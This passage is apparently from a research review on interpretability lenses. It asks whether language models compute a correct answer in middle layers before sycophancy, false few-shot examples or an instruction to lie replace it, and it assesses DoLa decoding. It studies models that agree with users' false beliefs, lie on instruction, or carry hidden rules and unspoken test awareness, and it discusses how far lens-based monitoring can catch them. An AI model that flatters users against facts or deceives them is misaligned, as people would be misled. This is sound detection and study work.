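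Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the lenses on problems where the model has to work out something it never writes. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments of words below 58%. Across six sets of such problems, the tuned lens recovered the fewest unspoken steps, and almost none on two of them, although it was the best predictor of the output at every depth. A truth that the model is about to contradict is like "Mars" here, because the model may have worked it out but won't say it. The logit lens, though older and cruder, is therefore better for finding such a truth, at least in the layers where it works.

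Gurnee and colleagues found that in the lowest third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from the constant b_l. In effect, the lens's output there did not depend on the input. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, against about a third at the last layer, and later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions. They interpret the early tokens as statistical guesses the model makes before it has much context, and report that variations on the lens support this. But a constant like b_l, fitted to match the model's average output, would also favour common tokens, whatever the state contained. The constant seems the simpler explanation for the lowest layers, though Gurnee and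 colleagues studied a different model.

Gupta and colleagues' findings about middle layers have firmer support. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted options rose to the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them later. To check this without a lens, they copied states from a sentiment task, in which the model judged a text "positive" or "negative", into a run on multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter when they copied an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a late one. The switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated. Before the model settles on an answer, however, the leading option can be just a default. On the sentiment task, the model favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. Likewise, a "True" read from a middle layer may mean only that "True" is one of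 the permitted answers.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed a third lens. They nudge a middle state and measure how the final states change, at that position and at later ones. They average the table of these effects, called a Jacobian, over a thousand passages of text to get one matrix J_l per layer. The lens is softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l)), where norm is the usual rescaling. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves h_l unchanged. No one trains J_l to match the output, so training doesn't push the lens to jump to the answer. It recovered more unspoken steps than either older lens on all six sets of problems, and when the researchers swapped one unspoken concept for another along its directions, the model's answer changed to match more often.

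This lens still reads states in terms of words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that its reading is an expectation over outputs the model may go on to produce, so it covers words the model might say at some point, not just the next one. The lens captures only a small part of the state. In Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, the component that a couple of dozen of its word directions can rebuild never exceeded 10% of the variation. They do not think monitoring this part alone would catch every plan a model might carry out.

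### Directions that match no word

Directions that the lenses miss can still control what a model does. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted "function vectors" for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, from six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average state after 15 worked examples minus the average state with none. Adding it to the model's state could make the model do the task without examples. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, this worked even though the logit lens, applied to the model's unsteered states, hardly ever had the right answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. In 3 others, the answer was readable but steering failed.

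Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the unembedding and got incoherent lists of words, even for vectors that worked more than 90% of the time. The vectors seem to encode an instruction to compute something rather than the answer. If the instruction "give a false answer" were encoded this way, a lens could miss it completely.

The study is weaker evidence that the lens misses answers the model has already computed, because an unsteered model may not have computed the answer yet. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, so in those the information was present in a form the lens could not read. No method found it in the other five. The scoring also favored steering, which succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the lens had to show it as the very next token. The tuned lens in this study could only scale and shift each number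 in the state separately, so its failure to close most of the gaps is little evidence about how the full version would perform.

### How much a reading is worth

*Overthinking the Truth*, which used the logit lens to follow models given false examples, defends the lens against the objection that it detects too little. A trained probe can search thousands of dimensions and often find an answer that the model never uses. The logit lens finds an answer only if it lies along a direction from which the model itself later decodes its output. That is a harder test to pass, and the paper calls the result "more meaningful". The tuned lens keeps part of this advantage because it is trained to match the model's own output, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model hasn't computed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave up this safeguard when it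 trained a second lens on the correct answers.

The argument supports only positive readings. A state can hold a truth that the model uses without aligning it with any output word, as with "plasma", so failing to find "Canberra" is poor evidence that the state lacks it. Even a positive reading does not show that the model uses what was found, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

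*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures this asymmetry by comparing the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model put its content into words. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle depth. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. The opposite almost never happened. The model may have worked out some of those answers while processing the new prompt, so 24.4% is probably an upper estimate of how often Patchscopes read a correct answer from the hidden state that the logit lens missed.

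The same paper found that a tuned lens agreed with the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time, and the results in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also changed little when one lens replaced the other. Neither finding shows that the choice of lens is unimportant in general. The first tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, whereas Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens. A tuned lens whose correction starts as the identity initially gives the same output as the logit lens, and so few examples may not change it much. The second test was exploratory and used a single training run.

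Several practical choices can also change what a lens appears to show. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) observes that, in a fake-news task with answers A and B, the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of either answer. Researchers can compare only the answer options, but the model may then appear to favour one when both have almost no probability. If A has a probability of 0.02% and B has 0.01%, A gets 67% in the comparison. The choice of words matters for the Jacobian lens too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used that lens, just before the reply, to predict whether a model built to study unspoken awareness of being tested would emit a marker. The median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.53, close to guessing, with Anthropic's readout and 0.72 with an extended word list.

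How a model acquired its behaviour also affects what the lens shows. *How to train your model organism* (2026) retrained a model that had a hidden decision rule to make it more capable and its writing more natural. An automated auditor using the logit lens's tokens then recovered the rule with 0.76 accuracy, up from 0.56. Part of the rule was to answer "No" for BMW cars, and in the retrained model "BMW" ranked near the top of the readings when the car being a BMW decided the answer.

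Looking at the depth at which a trajectory settles may avoid the problem of interpreting particular words, but for ordinary errors, depth alone is too weak a signal to identify a wrong answer. Belrose and colleagues found that the questions Pythia 12B settled in later layers also tended to be ones it took longer to learn in training. A model might therefore also settle late when it is about to say something false. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested this for ordinary errors with the tuned lens. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

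## Does the right answer appear in the middle layers before a wrong one replaces it?

Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney, and the model agrees, although it answers "Canberra" when nobody offers an opinion. "Canberra" might lead in the earlier layers of the last column until later layers override it. Or the user's opinion might reach that column early and steer the model to "Sydney" before "Canberra" ever leads, which we can call prevention. The model gives the same reply either way, but a researcher reading that column could recover the right answer only if there was an override.

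Researchers have looked for these patterns in models that see false worked examples, hear a user's mistaken opinion or receive an instruction to lie.

### False worked examples

The best-known evidence for override comes from *Overthinking the Truth*, in which Halawi and colleagues gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, then a new text to classify. They used 14 datasets, on tasks such as judging sentiment, spotting hate speech and sorting news by topic. In the main condition, they mislabeled every example in a consistent way. For instance, every sports story might be labeled "business" and every business story "science".

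With 40 such examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correctly labelled ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J's preference for the specific wrong label that fit the pattern was also about twice as strong as it was without examples, so the model was imitating the error rather than just making more random mistakes.

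Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the lower layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were true or false. At what they call the critical layers, accuracy kept rising after true examples but fell after false ones. In GPT-J this split happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama-2-7B at layers 13 to 17. They call the fall "overthinking", because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

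To find the cause, they set the output of GPT-J's later components to zero. Averaged over the 14 datasets, its accuracy was:

| Components removed after layer 16 | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing everything in the late layers, so most of the harm came from these heads, which fetch information from other positions. The effect was largest in GPT-J. The same treatment raised accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and only 0.9 in GPT-NeoX-20B, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each accuracy figure.

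Some of the late heads copy false labels. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that instead copy the labels of earlier items in the same category as the current one. In the false examples of a toy dataset, tomato, garlic and kale were labelled "sport". When the model reached "beet", a "false induction head" attended to the labels after the other vegetables and raised the score of "sport".

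They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most on the toy dataset, about 1% of the total, and switched them off on the 14 real datasets. The gap between accuracy after true examples and accuracy after false ones shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy after true examples fell little. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap. This is strong evidence that the heads cause some of the imitation, because the researchers chose them on one dataset and tested them on others. More than 60% of the gap remains unexplained.

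### Did the model know better?

Halawi and colleagues began by conjecturing that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. But the middle layers may simply classify the new text by the ordinary meaning of the labels, with the examples taking effect only in later layers. The middle layers would then hold roughly what the model would have said without the examples. No part of the network would have detected that the labels were false and then copied them anyway.

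Several of the paper's results fit this explanation. Below the critical layers, true examples helped no more than false ones. Halawi and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't encode whether each example is correct until after those layers, and that late heads then attend to this information. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews, the middle layers did no better than chance after false examples, as we would expect if those layers relied on the usual meanings of the label words.

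The table also supports this. With everything after layer 16 removed, GPT-J still scored 16 points lower after false examples than after true ones, so the false examples had already caused more than half of the loss in accuracy by that layer. Stopping early also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were *true*, so false examples don't cause all of the decline in late layers.

The late layers still override some right answers, since the right answer led more often at layer 16 than at the end. But the net difference in GPT-J is about ten questions in a hundred, and the answer being replaced looks more like a first guess than a considered judgement. That guess may be useful to someone who wants the right answer, but it is poor evidence that the model was hiding anything.

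### A user's mistaken opinion

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong, is closer to what happens in real conversations. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. That average includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one.

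To follow the answer through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used the logit lens and rescaled the four options' logits at each layer:

score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

The lowest-scoring option gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Up to about layer 10, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was ahead. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead in the runs where the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead in the runs where the user gave one.

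When the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer. The paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge, but its curves fit better with the opinion preventing that preference from forming. Wang and colleagues also write that opinions "prevent the emergence of fact-based preferences". The curves are averages, so the model may have briefly favored the right answer in some runs.

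Their patching experiment does not settle the question. At layer 32, the last layer, copying a state from a run without an opinion into a run with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse copy raised it to 47%. But the state at that layer already holds the answer, so copying the state also copies the answer, whatever the middle layers did.

A later study, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to a proper test. It used Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the same Llama model. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the user named no option, still answered correctly when they swapped the options' letters or texts, and got wrong once the user named a wrong option. So in every remaining case, the model gave a wrong answer even though it could produce the right one.

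In Llama, the logit lens showed all four options close to 25% until layer 16. After that the user's option rose. Since the lens misses anything that is not yet in the form of an answer, Chen and colleagues also copied the state at the last token from the run without an opinion into the run with one, a layer at a time. They measured how much of the original logit margin came back:

recovery = (m_patched − m_opinion) / (m_plain − m_opinion)

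Here the margin m is the right option's logit minus the logit of the user's option. If m is 4 without an opinion, −2 with one and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Recovery alone is ambiguous because the copied state might bring the right answer with it. A control experiment tests this by leaving out the stated opinion and swapping the letters of two options, so that the right answer moves from D to B, for instance. Copying a state from the original run can then bring back "D" only if that state already contains the choice of D. Copying states from layer 17 onward brought back the original letter, while copying from earlier layers hardly did so at all.

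When the prompt included the user's opinion, recovery began at around layer 12. For several layers, therefore, the last column contained something about the opinion but not yet an answer. When the researchers replaced the state at that stage, the model tended to find the right answer. This is good evidence of prevention, in which the opinion arrives first and biases the search for an answer.

Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a group of early attention heads. Probes on these heads could read the user's option, but could read the right one weakly at best. Later heads that normally fetch the right answer fetched the user's option instead. Switching off a few of the early heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy, though in Mistral and Gemma the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user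 described an option without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads were not just copying a letter.

When the user gives no opinion, the late attention heads retrieve the answer from the position of the correct option. If the user's opinion makes them retrieve from another option, the right answer may still be present at the correct option's position even though it never appears in the last column, but the experiment did not test this.

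### Where sycophancy looks more like override

Chen and colleagues got a different result when the user objected to a right answer and asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original answer, and restoring their outputs from before the objection moved the model back towards it. The researchers infer that these heads suppress the right answer.

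That is closer to override, but the model had already written the right answer in its previous turn. The attention heads could have taken it from the conversation, so it may not have formed in earlier layers at the same token position. Finding the answer in a head's output with a probe also doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses that answer.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a sharper switch. The researchers attributed a wrong hint to a board-certified physician and tracked the right and hinted answers with the logit lens. The hinted answer overtook the right one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, the probability of the right answer collapsed at that point, which suggests that it had been higher before. However, the paper's criterion only requires the hinted answer to lead by at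 least 5 percentage points from some layer on, so the two answers could have been tied before then. Chen and colleagues saw the options in Llama stop being tied at the same layer, 17.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the strongest case for override, using twelve models of up to 72 billion parameters. Pandey compared prompts in which the user states a false belief with prompts in which the belief is true, and ranked attention heads by how much their outputs differed. Pandey then ranked the heads again using plain true and false statements. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

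The experiments show that these heads respond to errors and that, at least in Gemma-2-2B, they reduce sycophancy. They show less clearly that the error signal is present when a model agrees with a user's false belief. The comparison averages over all prompts with a false belief, and Gemma-2-2B did not agree with the user on most of them. If removing the signal makes the model agree, the model may also agree when the signal happens to be weak. A better test would look for the signal only in the runs where the model agreed.

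A model can register that "Sydney" is wrong without ranking "Canberra" first. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness and theirs reflect the user's opinion, and a model could well have both. It might carry a signal that the user is mistaken while the opinion still determines which answer it retrieves. Pandey's results would then be an example of a truth signal existing alongside the answer, and Chen's of the opinion preventing the model from retrieving the right answer.

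### Readable long before it matters

A clear signal in a middle layer may have no effect at that layer. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three styles of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. They gave the model 948 situations with a persona prompt for each style. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the style 57.8% of the time, but probes on the hidden states identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Without persona prompts, when only the situation suggested a style, a probe at layer 18 was 96.7% accurate.

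The styles were furthest apart at layer 18, but deleting the directions that distinguished them at that layer had almost no effect. The same deletion had about 80 times as much effect at layer 22 for the warm style and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding one. Under the logit lens, the styles looked nearly identical until about layer 23, and the model settled on its output around layers 32 and 33.

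So information can become readable several layers before the model uses it and many layers before the lens shows it. "Uses" may overstate this, because even at the best layer the deletion had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer's state. The model evidently holds the same information in other directions too. The study also doesn't test for override or prevention, because the probes detected how the model was agreeing rather than what the right answer was.

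### An instruction to lie

Experiments in which a model is told to lie give better evidence that a truth signal appears before the wrong answer. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Llama-2-70b-chat judged easy scientific statements with 96% accuracy when told to be honest and 4% when told to lie. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head's output in the honest runs and applied it to the lying runs. A probe that detects the answer the model is about to give should label true statements false and false statements true in the lying runs.

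Up to about layer 23 of the model's 80, a fair number of probes still worked on the lying runs, some with about 90% accuracy. Above that, many fell to around 10%, which means the signal was still there but with its sign reversed. The lower layers therefore contain a signal that correlates with the truth of a statement, whatever the model is about to say. The researchers suggest that the model estimates the truth and then negates it at around layers 19 to 23, but they acknowledge that the reversed signal could represent the model's intention or its answer token.

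They also erased the information about truth that a linear probe could read, five layers at a time. This affected the model's accuracy most at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29, so the model seems to rely on the signal there. But the lie replaces a truth signal, not an answer the model was ready to output. The signal appears well below layer 40, where this model starts to write its answer, and the experiment doesn't show "True" ranking first and then being overtaken.

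Patching shows that much of the work happens earlier in the text as well. The researchers found 46 heads in layers 19 to 23, 0.9% of all the model's heads, whose outputs they could copy from an honest run to make a lying model answer correctly 83% of the time. That result required copying the outputs at the last 25 tokens:

| Tokens patched | Accuracy of the lying model |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
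| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

If the lie formed mainly at the last token, patching that token alone should have been enough. The copied outputs came from an honest run on the same statement, so they might have carried the right answer as well as the instruction to be honest. The experiment therefore does not isolate a mechanism that switches lying on or off. Patching the same heads also worked with other prompts and subjects, though less well on some. With the original pair of prompts, the patched model got only 40% of statements about inventions right.

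Two informal analyses posted on a research forum extend this to smaller models. One compared the direction from true to false statements in honest and lying runs of Llama-2-7b-chat. Honest and lying runs separated at around layer 8, and true and false statements at around layer 13. The directions in the two kinds of run were parallel at first but opposite by about layer 19. The instruction to lie was therefore already present when the truth signal appeared, and the signal reversed within a few layers. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, the directions never reversed, and the model did not lie when told to.

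The other analysis found that lens predictions settle later, and stay more spread out, when a 7-billion-parameter model lies than when it tells the truth. This could reflect suppression of the right answer, but a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the probabilities would be more spread out during a lie even if the right answer never appeared.

Huan and colleagues traced a lie across token positions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the template tokens between the question and the reply, attention heads retrieve the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and the word "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. The final position reads the result soon afterwards. On multiple-choice questions, the same model doesn't start to retrieve an answer at the final position until layer 17. If the depths are similar for both tasks, the lie reaches the final position before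 any answer has formed there.

The template tokens matter much less when the model tells the truth, which suggests that some of the computation at those tokens is specific to lying. Huan and colleagues switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads and cut its lies to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. But they chose those heads because switching them off reduced lying, and some of the heads may simply read the instruction to lie. Without them, the model might tell the truth only because it could no longer read that instruction.

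### Larger and newer models

The depth at which a wrong answer takes over varies from model to model. The wrong answer in the physician's hint took over about halfway up Llama-3.1-8B, two-thirds of the way up Gemma-2-9B and four-fifths of the way up Qwen3-8B. To read a model just before this happens, a researcher would have to find the right depth for that model, and probably for that kind of pressure.

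The broader patterns may generalize better across models, but there is little evidence. Halawi and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on overthinking, but their models had at most 20 billion parameters and are now several years old. Chen's evidence for prevention comes from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lying does depend on size, since the prompts that made Llama-2-70b-chat lie worked poorly on its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Pandey also reports a logit-lens signal that peaked in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, with an excess of 127%, but showed no such excess in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey attributes the changes at scale to larger models spreading the same information over more components. If so, a method that detects override in a small model could miss it in a large one.

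Later training can also change the behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to version 3.3, its sycophancy rate in Pandey's tests fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 only fell from 57 to 51. Deleting the sycophancy direction raised the rate by 27 percentage points in the new version and by 10.5 in the old one. This is a single pair of large models, but it suggests that a model that rarely gives in to users may still have the mechanism Pandey describes.

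None of these experiments tested the strongest current models, and most made the model answer immediately, often with a single letter or word. Current models often reason in writing before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a tuned lens to investigate whether sycophancy is already fixed at the input or develops during that reasoning.

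## Does contrasting late layers with early ones make answers more truthful?

Researchers have also used middle-layer predictions to change what a model says. Layer-contrast decoding chooses each token by comparing the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer. The best-known method is *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which targets unintended errors, where a model has learned a fact but still gives a false answer.

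One example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" fits the sentence and is likely at every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes more likely in the upper layers. If factual knowledge generally affects the prediction this late, subtracting the early prediction from the final one should favor correct answers.

They found some support for this in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. For each token in a set of news texts, they identified the earlier layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's. It was layer 20 or higher for 59% of tokens in names and 22% of other tokens. So the model often revises its predictions for names in late layers, but the measurement doesn't show whether the revisions make them more accurate.

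### One token, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it is about to answer "Sydney" by mistake. These invented numbers use a vocabulary of four words:

| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Final ÷ layer 16 | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 19% |
| "Canberra" | 10% | 25% | 40% | 4.0 | 77% |
| "the" | 39.9% | 24.5% | 9% | 0.23 | 4% |
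| "kiwi" | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10 | removed |

DoLa first applies the unembedding to several candidate layers, here 16 and 24, much as the logit lens does. This is known as early exit. It then picks the candidate whose prediction is furthest from the final one, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

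Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds 1 bit. It is 0.15 bits for layer 16 and 0.04 bits for layer 24, so DoLa picks layer 16, the layer with the larger divergence. DoLa makes a new choice for every token.

Next, a plausibility filter removes every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. The top token has 50%, so the cutoff is 5% and the filter removes "kiwi". Without the filter, "kiwi" would score highest because its probability rose tenfold.

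Each remaining token gets the score log(q_final / q_early), where q is the token's probability at the given layer, and softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The probability of "Canberra" quadrupled between the two layers while that of "Sydney" stayed the same, so "Canberra" ends up with the higher probability.

For any two tokens that pass the filter, the method amounts to subtracting one logit margin from another:

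m_DoLa = m_final − m_early

"Canberra" trails "Sydney" by 1.61 in layer 16 and by 0.22 in the final layer, so it leads by 1.39 under DoLa. DoLa favours whichever answer gained on the other between the two layers, even if that answer led in neither layer.

### Late knowledge and overthinking

This seems to conflict with overthinking, where later layers turn an earlier layer's right answer into a wrong one. Suppose layer 16 had given "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 20%, with the same final prediction as before. The probability of "Sydney" would then have risen after layer 16, so DoLa would make the model more confident in its mistake.

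Both findings can be true if they concern different kinds of questions. In the overthinking experiments, late attention heads copied false labels from the prompt. The questions used to test DoLa have no such labels, so the model has to rely on facts from its training. Late layers might add true information in that case.

Both can also hold for a single question, in different layers. If the right answer becomes more likely up to layer 20 and then somewhat less likely, a contrast with layer 8 could help while a contrast with layer 20 would hurt. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the two papers together as evidence that predictions of factual tokens are still changing in the last few layers. The two papers agree on this, but the change can go in either direction.

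A third possibility is that early layers don't favour either answer, as Gupta and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In the models it plots, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers begin to climb at the same layer. Subtracting an early margin near zero barely changes the final margin, so the contrast has little effect on which answer scores higher.

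None of these studies tested DoLa on a model told to lie. If such an instruction works by overriding the truth in late layers, DoLa should make the lie more likely, because it favors words whose probability rises between the early and late layers.

### The original gains

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, where a model picks the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. The table gives some of their scores, in percent, without and with DoLa. "Best answer first" is how often the model scores the best answer highest, and "weight on true answers" is the share of its total probability that goes to true options.

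| Model | TruthfulQA: best answer first | TruthfulQA: weight on true answers | TruthfulQA: written answers true and informative | FACTOR (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

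The largest gains are in the second column, and part of them comes from how the researchers computed the score. They left out the final softmax for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions only, because this gave better results. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's score rose only half as much, to 52.2 instead of 63.8. The first column tests more directly whether DoLa changes the model's preferred answer, and only the smallest model improved much on it.

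The gains on written answers also reflect both more true answers and fewer refusals to answer. With DoLa, the share of true answers rose by 10 to 12 points in LLaMA-7B and 13B. In LLaMA-33B it fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the share of "I have no comment" replies also fell, from 38% to 8%. The judge counts that reply as true but uninformative, so answering more questions raised the combined score for truth and informativeness. For example, LLaMA-33B declined to comment on the effects of red shoes without DoLa, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

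DoLa also made some real corrections. LLaMA-33B's output gave July 4, 1776 as the signing date of the Declaration of Independence, and DoLa changed this to August 2, the correct date. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, later ran DoLa on the same four models and two others of similar age. With DoLa, all six ranked the best answer first more often, by 1.6 to 9.3 points. So the multiple-choice gain seems real on older models without chat training, though smaller than the headline figures.

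### Which layers to contrast

DoLa looks for its early layer within one range of layers, not the whole network. The researchers divide the layers into two to four ranges and pick the best one using questions with known answers. They always chose the top range for TruthfulQA, such as layers 60 to 79 of LLaMA-65B's 80, and chose the bottom range for FACTOR.

Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the options. TruthfulQA's options are short and state the fact in a few words, and the model revises its predictions for those words in its late layers. FACTOR's options are long sentences full of ordinary words, and contrasting with lower layers works better for them.

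That explanation has not held up well on other models. When Sakai and colleagues repeated the selection, Mistral-7B did best with the lower half of its layers on both benchmarks, and Gemma-7B did best with the upper half. LLaMA-3.1-8B reversed the original pattern, doing best with the lower half on TruthfulQA and the upper half on FACTOR. The best range therefore seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the kind of text, so we can't take it to show where facts enter.

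### Tests on newer models

*Steering off Course* found that most of DoLa's improvements were not statistically significant outside the original LLaMA models and Pythia. Chat models are a harder test because their training has already made them more accurate on questions like those in TruthfulQA.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested seven DoLa settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some chose the early layer from a range, and others always used layer 8, 16 or 24. When the model used greedy decoding, which takes the top-scoring token each time, a judge model rated 61.0% of its written answers both true and informative. With the DoLa settings, the figure was between 58.0% and 60.0%.

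Those differences are two to six of the 200 questions, so they are not evidence that DoLa does harm. Sun's 95% interval for another method, tested on the same number of questions, was about 9.5 points either way. If DoLa's interval is similar, a gain of 12 points is unlikely, but a gain of a few points is still possible. Sun also had to write a new implementation of DoLa because the official code doesn't support Llama 3. By contrast, having the model reason in writing before it answered added 12 points on the same questions.

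Sun's other results give reason to distrust small differences in any of these studies. The same 100 answers scored between 76% and 83%, depending on the judge's instructions. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the same greedy answers scored 61.1% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Having the model criticise and revise its answers raised the score by 3.1 points when Llama judged them but lowered it by 3.9 when GPT-6 Astra did. Sun did not rescore the DoLa answers this way.

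Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, tested DoLa on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The combined score for written answers rose from 37.3% to 52.6% because the share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, while the share of true ones fell from 88.9% to 79.1%. As with LLaMA-33B, the model declined to answer less often and made more mistakes. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions that rewards only correct answers, the score barely changed, from 67.0% without DoLa to 67.3% with it.

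### Confident mistakes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. They asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Each pair was a base model and the assistant its developer had trained from it. The assistants made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

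The leading token's margin over the next one, measured with the logit lens, stayed near zero for the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4 within three layers. This happened for both confident right answers and confident errors. If facts appear only in the late layers, unfounded confidence does too, and contrasting late layers with early ones would amplify both.

Huang and colleagues tried 24 layer-contrast settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. They accepted a setting only if it preserved at least 97% of the right answers. Under that rule, the best settings corrected two to four more answers than they spoiled. One contrast with a middle layer of Mistral-7B corrected 22 errors but spoiled 16 right answers. The harshest setting preserved only 1% of Qwen's right answers.

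These tests used a simpler formula than DoLa's, subtracting a fraction of an earlier layer's scores from the final ones. Standard DoLa could hardly have changed the answers. Its plausibility filter removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, so when the top token has more than about 91%, no alternatives remain.

In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer contrast removed 8.3% of confident errors, more than any of the four other methods tested. An error counted as removed even if the model only hedged or declined to answer, so the figure overstates how often the model gave the right answer instead.

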